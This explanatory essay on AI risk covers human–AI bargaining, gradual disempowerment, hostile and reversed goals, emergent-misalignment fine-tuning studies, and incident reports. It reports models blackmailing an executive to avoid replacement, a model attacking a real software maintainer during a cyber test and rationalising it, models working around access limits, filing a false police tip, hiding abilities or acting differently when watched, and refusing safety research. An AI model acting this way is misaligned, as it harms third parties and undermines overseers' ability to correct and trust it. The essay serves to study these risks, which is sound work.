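If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 800, or 560 units. If they wait, the most they can get in the first year is 100. After that, the AI could expect 0.9 × 720, or 648 units, from a war over the remaining 900, so it would not accept less. That leaves people with at most 252, and a total of 352. They do better by fighting, even though war wastes 200 units that both sides could have shared. The AI could prevent the war by promising people 460 units in the later years, but it would later gain by breaking its promise.

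Goldstein expects such shifts in power to be unusually large and sudden with AI, because more computing power and data make systems more capable, some abilities appear abruptly, and AIs may help to build better AIs. He reports that a productive trading relationship can give a rising power less reason to demand new terms, which supports the case for contracts. But some bargains themselves shift power. For example, if people compromise by letting an AI improve itself a little, they also make it a little more powerful.

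Salib and Goldstein admit that rights might only delay a conflict and make it worse. A moderately powerful AI could grow rich through trade and use its wealth to become strong enough to be certain of winning. They suggest forbidding AIs from buying weapons or upgrading themselves without human oversight, with severe penalties for violations. People could also build an emergency system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked. These measures work as long as people can detect violations and punish them. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would make no difference to an AI that no longer has anything to fear or gain from people.

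People could instead halt AI development before the balance of power shifts toward AI, but they would have to know when to do so. Mohseni shows that if people stop any AI that proves highly capable, even an aligned AI may have a reason to hide its abilities, as long as hiding them has little downside and it values continuing to operate.

### Losing influence without a fight

Even a lasting peace could leave people worse off than before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks broke down, and for people this may be less than they used to have. Mohseni models how much an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them in exchange for their help. If it could produce 70% of its output without them, it would give up at most 30% of the resources to keep them working. If people need 20% to live as well as before, a deal could still give them that much. Once the AI can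 produce 90% alone, it would give up no more than 10%, which is less than they need.

Threats can make up some of the difference. If the AI needs no help, people must be able to destroy more than 20% of what it could produce. Sabotage that does a fixed amount of damage becomes a weaker threat as the AI's output grows. But technology may also reduce the share people need. If the AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, people could live as well as before on far less than 20%.

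In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence in this way without any AI trying to take it. As Mohseni summarises their argument, economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation removes that reliance.

The price of a machine's time limits what a person can earn for the same work. In the repair example, an AI does ten times as much per hour as a person. If it rents for $10 an hour, no employer who cares only about the repairs will pay a person more than $1 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, the limit falls to 10 cents. People could escape this limit by moving into new kinds of work, or into jobs where customers want a human. They could also live on income from shares and land, as the economist Robin Hanson has proposed, for as long as the law protects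 what they own.

A government that depends on taxes from workers has a practical reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that depends on human soldiers and officials has to worry about whether they will obey. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the work, these incentives would weaken. Elections might continue, but officials would lose less by ignoring the results. This could happen without anyone wanting people to lose power. For example, a company might replace its managers with AI only because its competitors had.

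Competition could also favour misaligned AIs. In another of Mohseni's models, AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned systems leave 10% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned systems and take half the resources of each one caught, misaligned systems lose 15% on average and die out. If monitors catch only 15%, the average loss is 7.5% and misaligned systems spread. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, there is a tipping point. With an initial detection rate of 30%, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

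These results assume that nobody changes the rules in time. Voters and governments still have great power over AI companies, and they could tax automation or share out its profits long before human work became worthless. But Mohseni points out that someone has to enforce the law. If AIs enforce it, people depend on the AIs' goals again. If a small group controls the chips that AI needs, that group keeps its influence, and everyone else depends on how it treats them.

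Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI that could always use more land and energy would bid for what people own, and those whose work had lost its value would struggle to match its offers.

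## Goals that aim at harming people

An AI could outbid people for land without being hostile to them, but an AI with a hostile final goal would count their losses as gains, which is why Turner made such "evil" goals an exception to his conjecture. Hostile behaviour doesn't always come from a hostile goal, though, and some goals about people could lead an AI to treat them worse than an indifferent AI would.

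### Hostile ends, hostile means and distorted care

An AI that locks an engineer out of a control room may have a final goal of making engineers suffer, or it may have the goal of making paperclips and expect this engineer to switch it off. In the second case, hostility is only a means to making paperclips. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes incentives of this second kind. An AI with such incentives stops once the threat has gone, and it changes a password instead of hurting the engineer if that takes fewer resources. An AI with a final goal of harming people would continue after the threat had gone, and would sacrifice other goals to do so.

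In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want. An AI is spiteful by this definition if it punishes cheats even when nobody is left to deter, but not if it punishes them to deter others.

Spite also makes peace harder to reach. In the earlier example of an even war that destroys a fifth of the resources, each side expects 40% from fighting, so an indifferent AI accepts any share above 40%. Suppose the AI also loses half a unit of value for each unit that people get. War is then worth 40 − ½ × 40 = 20 to it, and a share of x is worth x − ½ × (100 − x), so it accepts only a share above about 47%. People will still give up at most 60%, so the range of shares both sides would accept shrinks from 40–60% to about 47–60%.

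An AI that harms people as a means to its goal can be worse for them than one that harms them as a by-product. An AI that is only clearing land might overlook a few families in a shelter, but one that wants to stop people from building something that threatens it has a reason to look for them. An AI that uses threats could be worse still. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considers an AI that shares human values but can be blackmailed. The most effective threat against it is to do whatever people would find most terrible. A paperclip maximiser that wanted concessions from such an AI would have a reason to prepare to cause a great deal of suffering, even though it would gain nothing from the suffering itself.

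A distorted goal about people can be achieved only if people, or something like them, exist. For example, an AI trained to win approval might end up with the goal of creating as many approving minds as possible. Because persuasion is slow, it might rewire people's brains so that they approve of everything it does, and then make billions more people like them. A paperclip maximiser might kill these people, but it would have no reason to keep them in that condition. They might be placidly content or much worse off, because an AI that values only approval would be indifferent to how they feel.

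### A reversed sign

An accidental sign change could give an AI a hostile final goal. Suppose developers build an AI to maximise V, an exact statement of what people value. If one sign changes, the AI maximises −V, which marks the worst outcome on the scale Marklund and colleagues use.

Yudkowsky imagines a cosmic ray causing the change. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, replies that error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays, and he worries slightly more about human mistakes. In 2016, for example, a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to call a hackers' email illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

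The more accurately developers describe human values in an AI's goal, the worse the outcome for people if that goal is reversed. A reversed paperclip maximiser would try to minimise the number of paperclips. It might destroy every factory and kill the people who could rebuild them, but making people suffer would not further its goal.

One possible safeguard against a flipped sign is to add a decoy term, W, to the AI's intended goal, V. W puts a huge penalty on something nobody cares about, such as a certain string of characters written on paper. If the sign flips, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky expects an AI with the correct sign to leave W out of its successor, because nobody would ever write the string if W didn't mention it, and so removing W is the best way to prevent it.

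He prefers an early AI that has no description of the worst outcomes. People labelling examples for it would give death and anything worse the same label, so reversing its goal wouldn't single out outcomes worse than death. This would be difficult with language models, which learn what people dread from the same text as everything else.

### Almost the right goal

An AI's goal can also go badly wrong without being reversed. In another of Tomasik's examples, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and it creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness. Because the AI isn't aiming at suffering, each region of space would contain far less of it than under a reversed goal, but the total could still be enormous.

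An AI that has learned nothing about human values can't get them almost right, so Tomasik expects the risk from near misses to be close to zero if nobody works on alignment. He expects it to rise as the work gets closer to its target and to fall again if the work succeeds. He finds similar cases among people. Some Buddhists release captive animals out of compassion, and this has created a trade in which hunters catch birds for release and then wait to catch them again, which they wouldn't do if nobody cared about the birds.

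Tomasik also offers a rough calculation, which assumes that the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then remove at most that millionth, but an AI with the reversed goal would cause the maximum. The teaching therefore does more harm than good if the chance of reversal is above one in a million. Tomasik calls this simplistic, and it leaves out everything an aligned AI might do for people besides reducing suffering.

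He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than paperclip maximisers. An AI that got most human values right might at least refuse to torture anyone, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in agony if the results helped it make paperclips.

### Small targets and trained goals

Yudkowsky argues that most simple goals would merely result in people's deaths, and that far fewer goals would result in fates worse than death. A calculation with random goals supports him. If a goal assigns random values to 10,000 equally weighted outcomes, its correlation with human preferences averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √10,000, or 0.01. Even a mildly hostile correlation of −0.1 is ten standard deviations below the average, and the probability of a correlation that low or lower is less than one in 10²³.

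However, developers don't choose goals at random. If they try to give an AI human values, a single sign error could give it the opposite goal. If training on human writing makes goals about people more likely, it makes hostile and distorted goals more likely, as well as caring ones.

Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training could favour spite. If developers keep only the agent with the highest score in a group, an agent that is two points behind can win by gaining three points or by making its rival lose three. A reputation for revenge can also help an agent, because others give way to one that seems willing to fight however much it loses. An AI that imitates people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good. If a threat of extreme punishment works so well during training that nobody ever tests it, training never corrects its harshness.

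Macé and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this would happen. There is far more evidence about another route, in which a language model takes on the character of a villain.

### The insecure-code experiment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a finding they had made by accident. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the examples were 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw. None of the examples included a warning that the code was unsafe.

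The fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when Betley and colleagues asked for its philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

Quanta Magazine reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. Some open models showed the effect too. These rates include reckless advice and praise for dictators as well as threats against humanity, so the share of openly hostile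 answers was smaller.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several comparisons that helped to isolate the cause:

| Fine-tuning examples | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code, with no warning | Broadly misaligned |
| Only 500 different examples | Little misalignment |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | No misalignment |
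| The same insecure code, requested for teaching | No misalignment |
| Insecure code only after a trigger phrase | Misaligned only after the trigger |

The teaching version used the same code, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues also tested "jailbroken" models, which had been fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than the jailbroken models did but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, so its training had not simply removed its restraint.

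### Where the villain comes from

OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than absurd ones. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Rewarding incorrect answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

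To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, and looked for features that had become more active after the training. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A reasoning model rewarded for bad answers sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

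*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this into a general account of AI assistants. A language model first learns to imitate all kinds of characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example in that later training is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes the same code for a class on security.

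Newer work supports parts of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona inside a model before the narrow training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for the origins of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

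### Remedies, and what they leave behind

Wang and colleagues corrected the insecure-code model with only 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it has nothing to do with programming.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to "evil". Subtracting this vector after training made the model behave better but also made it less capable. Adding it during training worked better, somewhat like a vaccine. Because the vector already pushed the model toward evil, the model didn't have to change its own character to fit the bad examples, and it behaved well once the researchers stopped adding the vector. The vector is also a real example of how a sign error could turn a good goal into a bad one, since a developer who mistakenly added it after training instead of subtracting it would get a malicious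 model.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the request to make the bad behaviour acceptable, as the teaching version of the insecure-code data did. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for real bullying.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that remedies like these can hide the problem. GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers asked it to format its answers like the code in its training. Some models still misbehaved in coding contexts after 10,000 examples of good conduct. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version of the data was also misaligned when questions resembled its training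 requests, which the original study had missed.

### How well the finding has held up

The largest replication so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, covers eight open models and 13 sets of training data. It measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, one of which is anti-human sentiment, and removes test questions on the subject of the training. Each score is the share of the possible worsening that took place:

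(rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If 10% of a model's answers were bad before training and 55% were bad afterwards, for example, its score is 0.45 ÷ 0.9, or 0.5. The averages over all the training sets were:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Anti-human sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 |
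| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Models trained on good answers to the same requests scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the change. Model size made no clear difference. The two newest models were the least affected, but for Qwen3.8-27B this may be because the fine-tuning method changed less of its unusual architecture. Ministral also became less capable, which may have inflated its score.

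Averaged over these models, training on the insecure code itself produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions. Domingues and colleagues used one training recipe and one run for each combination, so other settings might give a different result. Training on bad advice seems to cause misalignment more reliably. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of unrelated questions, respectively.

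Other findings make the result harder to interpret. Training on peculiar but harmless data can produce misaligned answers as often as training on some malicious data. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, compared with 4.0% in earlier work on misaligned code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect is sensitive to small details of the training data.

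### A goal or a role

A model that says it wants to kill people may only be producing what the character it is playing would say. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded such a goal. The model probably picked it up from stories about AI.

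Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the fine-tuned models take on a general evil persona. They measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The further away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and data. In a similar test of models that were simply instructed to be evil, the average was −0.08, but individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, which weakens the contrast. Still, a model that gives evil answers mainly to questions close to its fine-tuning data doesn't behave much like an agent with a fixed goal.

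A hostile final goal should persist from one conversation to the next, survive small changes in wording and lead the agent to give up other things for it. The fine-tuned models' hostility looks more like a role than a goal, because they answer most questions normally and 120 examples can change their behaviour.

A model playing a role can still cause real harm if it has access to a bank account or a power grid. The role might also become fixed. Macé and colleagues describe how motives formed early in training could develop into a coherent goal, which the AI would then protect by behaving well until training ended. Marks and colleagues add that if the assistant a model portrays believes people have mistreated it, the model might portray it as resentful and so sabotage its developer.

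Researchers have left open whether anything behind the Assistant role has aims of its own. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a person tosses a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one about poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the person's words, it gave the result that led to the task it liked 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The version without assistant training usually treated the two results as about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. That influence was benign here, but a hostile character's preferences might affect text in the same way.

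### How bad and how likely

The probability of extinction is a poor measure of the danger from hostile goals, because an outcome can be worse than everyone's death. Greenblatt, for example, estimates that AIs that want people dead or changed beyond recognition contribute much less to the risk of extinction than industrial expansion does, but the worst hostile AIs might keep people alive.

Suppose that the extinction of humanity counts as a loss of 1, and that a typical outcome under a hostile goal counts as a loss of k. Hostile goals then carry the larger expected loss if

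(chance of a hostile outcome) × k > chance of extinction through indifference.

If the chances are 0.01% and 10%, k has to be above 1,000. An AI that killed everyone quickly out of hatred would have a k of 1, and one that only wanted to humiliate people at chess would have a k close to 0. But if an AI kept billions of people in torment for a million years, k could be far above 1,000 for anyone who thinks that suffering adds up over time. People who already count extinction as an enormous loss, mainly because it prevents a vast and happy future, will use a smaller k.

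*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that such risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. The claim about severity is easier to defend, because nobody has shown that training gives AI systems lasting hostile goals, let alone that it does so as often as it gives them indifferent ones. But near misses, threats and painful simulations could also cause suffering on this scale, even if no AI is hostile to people.

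Yudkowsky thinks developers should stay well away from fates worse than death even if they are very unlikely, because a small target is easier to avoid. Macé and colleagues propose precautions, some as simple as selecting agents for their own scores instead of for beating others. They aren't confident that these would work on an AI whose alignment had otherwise failed. They also see a possible drawback, since rivals might offer worse deals to a well-meaning AI if they believed it would never take revenge.

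## How common destructive goals are among trained systems

A goal is destructive if a capable AI pursuing it would leave people far worse off, whether the goal is hostile or merely indifferent. People who disagree about whether most misaligned AIs would be destructive are often counting different things. "Most" can refer to:

- most of the goals an AI could possibly have,
- most of the goals that training produces, or
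- most of the systems that gain real power.

Destructive goals can make up very different shares of possible goals, of trained systems' goals, and of powerful systems' goals. Suppose that nearly all possible goals are destructive, but training gives only 1% of systems such a goal. Out of 100,000 systems, 1,000 are then destructive. If half of those seize power, and one in a thousand of the harmless systems gains power for some ordinary reason, 500 destructive systems and 99 harmless ones hold power. About 83% of the powerful systems are then destructive, even though 99% of all systems are harmless. If people instead give power to 5% of the harmless systems, the destructive share of powerful systems falls to about 9%.

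### Counting possible goals

Proponents of the counting argument predict the goals of trained AIs from the range of possible goals. Training rewards an AI for how it behaves, and many goals can lead to the same good behaviour. An AI that wants to help people will behave well, but so will one that wants paperclips and expects its developers to retrain it if it misbehaves. Far more goals are of the second kind, since almost anything could take the place of the paperclips. Proponents conclude that a capable AI that behaves well in training probably has a goal of the second kind.

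Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network learns the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and then faces 1,000 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer the new questions, all compatible with what the network has learned, but fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁰ gets 90% of the answers right. Counting the possibilities would therefore lead us to expect the network to do no better than chance, yet networks often do well on new questions. The count leaves out the fact that training strongly favours some possibilities over others.

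The objection defeats any argument that treats all goals as equally likely. One reply is to count the settings of a network's weights instead of the ways it could behave. Far more settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones, which helps explain why networks learn. But this count favours simple goals, and Bostrom suspects that human welfare is much harder to specify than the digits of pi.

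A second reply is that the new questions in the example resemble the old ones. The agent that learned to collect a coin also did well while the coin stayed in its usual place. A developer can check a network's answers against thousands of held-out questions, but can't safely test what an AI would do if it had a real chance to take over.

Neither reply shows that destructive goals are likely. Together, the objection and the replies move the dispute from what is possible to what training favours. Some people then reason from earlier technologies, which have mostly done what their builders wanted. Others compare AI to invasive species, which tend to displace the species already there. Both conclusions depend mostly on the choice of comparison.

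Thorstad thinks disaster could result from "catastrophic underweighting", in which an AI gives far too little weight to some forms of human disempowerment. He considers the known failures of training far milder. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when they were plentiful and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, then cut down whole forests where they were scarcer. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer and narrower as systems train on a wider range of situations, and notes that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests is a mistake. However, tests in 2026 showed that a model can still make a mistake it is able to explain.

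### One destructive system among many

"Most systems are harmless" and "disaster is likely" can both be true. If each system has a 1% chance of being destructive, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one in 1,000 is destructive is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

The chance of having none is about one in 23,000.

The goals of AI systems are probably not independent, because many systems are copies of the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 1% chance of having a destructive goal. If all of them are copies of one model with the same goal, the probability that at least one is destructive is 1%. If they come from ten models whose goals are independent, it is about 10%. Different developers also use similar methods and data, so the goals of different models may be correlated. Suppose there is a 90% chance that those methods never produce destructive goals, and a 10%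 chance that they do so one time in ten. The average is still 1%, but the probability of at least one destructive system among the 1,000 is 10%.

Copies with the same weights can still behave differently from one run to the next. A model that does something harmful in a fifth of its runs has about a 90% chance of doing it at least once in ten runs. Shared goals make it less likely that any system is destructive, but they would also give a destructive AI hundreds of copies to help it.

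The calculation also says nothing about whether a destructive system would succeed. If the 1,000 systems are independent, the chance of at least one disaster depends heavily on how often each attempt works:

| Chance that a destructive system succeeds | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 63% |

If 990 harmless systems of similar ability help people detect and stop the other ten, success could be much rarer than one in 1,000. The 990 give much less protection if the most capable system is one of the ten, if they do not care enough to intervene, or if attack is much easier than defence. The calculation ignores the possibility that one early failure would lead people to change how they train or deploy the rest.

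### Blackmail in a fictional company

Researchers can't read an AI's final goals directly, so most of the evidence comes from behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 language models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model given an ordinary business goal learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

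Many of the models threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to replace them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models almost never used blackmail when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's plans. Telling them not to endanger people or misuse personal information made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

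These models were hostile to the executive only because he stood in their way. Some wrote that blackmail was unethical before they threatened him, so they were not simply unaware that it was wrong. The results most closely match what instrumental convergence predicts, though a model might also have blackmailed the executive because such stories usually continue that way.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often deployed models would do this. Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave few acceptable ways to protect the goal, and placed the incriminating email where the model was sure to find it. On the other hand, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7% of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. Tests may therefore understate how often models would behave this way if they believed the situation was real.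 At the time, Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use.

### The attack on a real software project

A year later there was one, although it happened during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well models could break into computer systems. It gave them capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 left the exercise and turned to a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

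This was the worst of several episodes. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The exercises also had no apparent solution because AISI had set them up incorrectly. According to Cyber Daily, AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, and AISI hadn't realised it needed to tell them not to manipulate people.

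Mythos 5 stated that the maintainer was simulated while it was attacking him. If it had sincerely believed this, the attack would have resulted from a factual mistake, and better information should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with offline replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the model partway through the attack with a summary of its work so far. They removed misleading wording from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person and that the model should not attack.

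Even with those two clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 sometimes called the maintainer simulated and attacked him. It continued the attack more consistently than any other model tested, often in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Across 225 replays for each of ten models, 42% ended with the model completing, attempting or preparing a harmful action. Opus 5.5 was the only model in the main comparison that never continued the attack. Even the models that stopped usually didn't undo what the summary showed they had already done to the maintainer.

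When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking he wasn't. In 83% of its answers it pointed out that his profile mentioned AI coding tools, which plenty of human programmers use. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be part of it, which assumes what it was trying to show. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial, although the date was correct.

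All the bad reasons supported carrying on. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer of them, so lack of ability can't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete their work, true or not, but they had no access to the training and their evidence is indirect. Anthropic reports that it looked for the cause of another incident involving Mythos 5 and found no single one.

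The replays make an honest mistake unlikely, and nothing in the findings suggests that the maintainer's suffering was one of the model's goals. The findings fit disregard much better, since the model could state that the attack would harm someone, but this had little influence on what it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly diagnoses motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Thorstad took GPT-4o's refusal to infect people with cancer as a sign that models can weigh moral reasons against a badly specified goal. But Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer even though it could also give the right answer about him, so a model's answers to moral questions are weak evidence about how it will act in the middle of a long task.

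### How much models differ

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the attack was a freak event. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. They then recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and what reasons it gave when it didn't:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
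|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

If practical obstacles were all that stopped GPT-5.5, a more capable version might get past them. OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often, which fits that explanation, although both usually gave better reasons when they held back. Opus 4.8's measured attack rate is also probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room for its reasoning before the test ended.

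The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor is the most encouraging result. It suggests that capable models don't behave destructively at a fixed rate, and that developers can change the rate a great deal within months. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, and tentatively attributes this to changes in training. But the newer Claude models also suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behave better or have become better at recognising when researchers are watching. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

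GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had thought real people were involved. But the attacks were outside its instructions either way, and the case of Mythos 5 shows that a model that says the people involved aren't real won't necessarily stop if they are.

### Rare incidents and a false police tip

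Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The outside partner that provided the exercises had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

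Four cases in 481 million transcripts is reassuringly few, but it doesn't measure how often Claude would do such things if it could. In most of the transcripts, the model had no access to the outside world and so could not attack anyone. In AISI's test, which combined internet access with an unsolvable task, the rate for one model was about one run in five. An automated search can also miss cases. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's usual monitoring would probably not have flagged one of the four, because the model's reasoning made its behaviour look justified.

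Lesser incidents are more common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

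One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that in July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. The department objected that the tip had gone undetected and unreported for two months.

A false tip could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person, but it brought the model no resources or influence. It looks like an error, or a failure to consider that real people might receive the form. Working around a fee is closer to what Mythos 5 did, though on a much smaller scale, because the model treated a limit as an obstacle. AISI has likewise found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities. These habits do little damage while models have limited abilities, but an AI that tried to get around every restriction would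 be far more dangerous if it could defeat the ones that keep it under control.

Evaluators gave four earlier models, working as coding assistants, the chance to sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research.

### Wrong goals or no consistent goal

An AI can fail by pursuing the wrong goal steadily, or by behaving so erratically that it pursues no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the average error into two parts:

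error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the variance divided by the mean squared error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

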